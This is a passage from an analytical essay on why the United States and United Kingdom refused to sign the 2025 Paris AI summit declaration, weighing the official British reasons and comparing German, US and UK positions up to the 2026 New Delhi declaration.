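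An official from a country that signed, who was present for the talks, gave the Financial Times another explanation. The official said language about multilateralism, or countries working through shared institutions, had put the Americans off. Unique Tokens reposted the article as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*.

The reports from Paris all come from anonymous sources, but a senior US official later said much the same in public. At the next summit, in India, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The reports are therefore probably right about both objections, although it is unclear which mattered more.

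### The British explanation

On the day of the signing, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesman at first said only that the UK would sign initiatives in its national interests. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a fuller statement that followed. In it, the government said it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but felt the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

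The UK government pointed out that it had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. A spokesperson also denied that it was following Washington, saying, "This isn't about the US." Alex Norris, a minister, repeated the denial the next morning, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025).

Members of parliament and peers kept asking for details. In March, the minister Feryal Clark answered that the UK had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This suggests that British negotiators asked for changes and did not get what they wanted. In April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Lord Vallance, the science minister, offered to write to her with the "precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's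 *AI* (2025).

The Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked again in July. Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, replied with a letter that repeated the February statement almost word for word. She added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation, which had to fit within "a broader global approach to AI security". She did not identify any sentence that the UK had wanted to add to the declaration or remove from it.

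### Is the British reason convincing?

The UK's criticism describes the Statement fairly, since the text contains nothing about weapons or cyberattacks. A late change to paragraph 4 had even removed a small step towards the clarity on governance that the UK wanted.

The footnote limiting the Statement to civil uses only partly answers the complaint about security. With that limit, the text could hardly have covered military AI, but much of national security is not military. A criminal group could use a commercial model to attack a power grid, for example, and the UK had persuaded the US, China and Germany to sign a text on such dangers at Bletchley.

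*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that only 26 countries, not including the UK or the US, supported the summit's separate text on military AI. This does not show that the UK's concern about security was insincere, because the UK may have disliked the text's restrictions on autonomous weapons.

Weakness is an odd reason for the government to reject a non-binding text, since signing would not have stopped the UK from doing more on security, alone or with others. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". The institute's director, Gaia Marcus, told Computer Weekly that the Statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits. So the institute partly shared the government's stated concern but was not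 persuaded that it explained the refusal.

A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that it did too little. Some reports cited by heise online gave a simpler explanation, that the UK did not want to oppose the US and saw little point in a declaration without the leading AI nation.

Some evidence suggests that the UK was not simply deferring to Washington. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the day before the signing that the UK would not soften its online safety rules to please the Americans. He also planned to go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including those of US companies. By signing the sustainability agreement, the UK endorsed one of the ideas that the US reportedly wanted to delete.

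Critics worried mostly about the UK's reputation. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, warned in its *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government risked its "hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. He wanted stronger action on misinformation in particular. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, cited the industry's growing need for energy and opportunities to work with US partners, not national security.

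### How the three governments compared

Germany, the US and the UK differed less over investment than over the other subjects at the summit. The table shows their positions in 2025.

| Subject | Germany | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Bound by the EU AI Act | Against "excessive regulation", critical of EU digital laws | Planned AI legislation and mandatory testing |
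| Investment | Wanted more private capital for European AI companies | Wanted the most powerful AI built at home with American chips | Wanted more data centres and AI investment |
| Safety | Signed a text with a short passage on trust and safety | Put opportunity ahead of safety | Wanted more attention to national security |
| International governance | Endorsed closer cooperation, including at the UN | Wanted international rules that favour AI development | Wanted more practical clarity |

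Scholz's call for more investment would have fit in Vance's speech. President Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France, according to CSIS. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said planned investment across Europe had reached €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* also quotes her promise to "cut red tape".

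Macron, like Vance, wanted less bureaucracy, but he and von der Leyen disagreed with Vance about whether rules help or hinder growth. They argued that people will not use AI they do not trust, and that some regulation is needed to earn that trust. Vance thought over-regulation would stop companies from taking the risks that progress requires. A government could therefore sign the Statement and still promote AI enthusiastically, as France and Germany both did.

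The British position was in some ways closer to the German than to the American one. The UK planned new rules for AI, supported work on sustainability and agreed with most of the Statement. It seems to have disagreed with Germany about whether the text was good enough to sign, while the US disagreed with some of the Statement's basic aims.

China's signature is another reason not to treat the signatories as a bloc. Its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, said in Paris that China wanted to help set global rules for AI, and Chinese officials criticised Western limits on access to the technology. Germany and China could both support wider access and international cooperation without agreeing on censorship or surveillance, because the Statement's general wording did not require agreement on either. China's signature alone is unlikely to explain the US refusal, since the US had signed the Bletchley Declaration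 alongside China.

### The India declaration

The split over summit declarations lasted only a year. Germany, the US, the UK and China all endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund as endorsers. The total later rose to 91, according to New India Samachar (2026).

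The wording was much easier for the US to accept. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the signatories promise to respect "national sovereignty". They mostly "take note" of projects, such as a collection of successful AI applications, without agreeing to join them. The text does not contain the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "governance", "human rights" or "safety", although it has a section on "secure and trusted AI" in which the signatories recognise "industry-led voluntary measures".

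Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the US may be open to voluntary cooperation even while it rejects binding rules and new global institutions. That is plausible but cannot fully explain the refusal, because the Paris Statement was also non-binding. The missing vocabulary probably mattered at least as much. Kratsios had told the summit that countries need not join international efforts that are "purely symbolic", but his government then endorsed a declaration that had no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

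The British endorsement is harder to reconcile with the reasons given in 2025. The Delhi text is no clearer on global governance, which it barely mentions, and its short section on security also avoids the "harder questions". If those gaps had been decisive in Paris, the UK should have had doubts about Delhi. The US signed this time, which gives some support to the view that the UK had not wanted to stand apart from Washington in Paris. The UK may also have preferred Delhi's emphasis on growth.

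But the UK later signed Macron's Paris Call, even though the US was not among its early signatories. The call covers severe risks, which are much closer to what the British government said was missing from the 2025 declaration. The government's stated reason for refusing that declaration was therefore probably genuine, even if the American refusal made it easier to act on.

Germany and the US also found other ways to cooperate. In June 2026 Germany joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of computer chips, AI technology and rare earths, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Pax Silica's founding declaration is non-binding, like the Statement that the US had refused to sign. The US also sent an adviser to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July, even though Kratsios had accused the forum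 of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".
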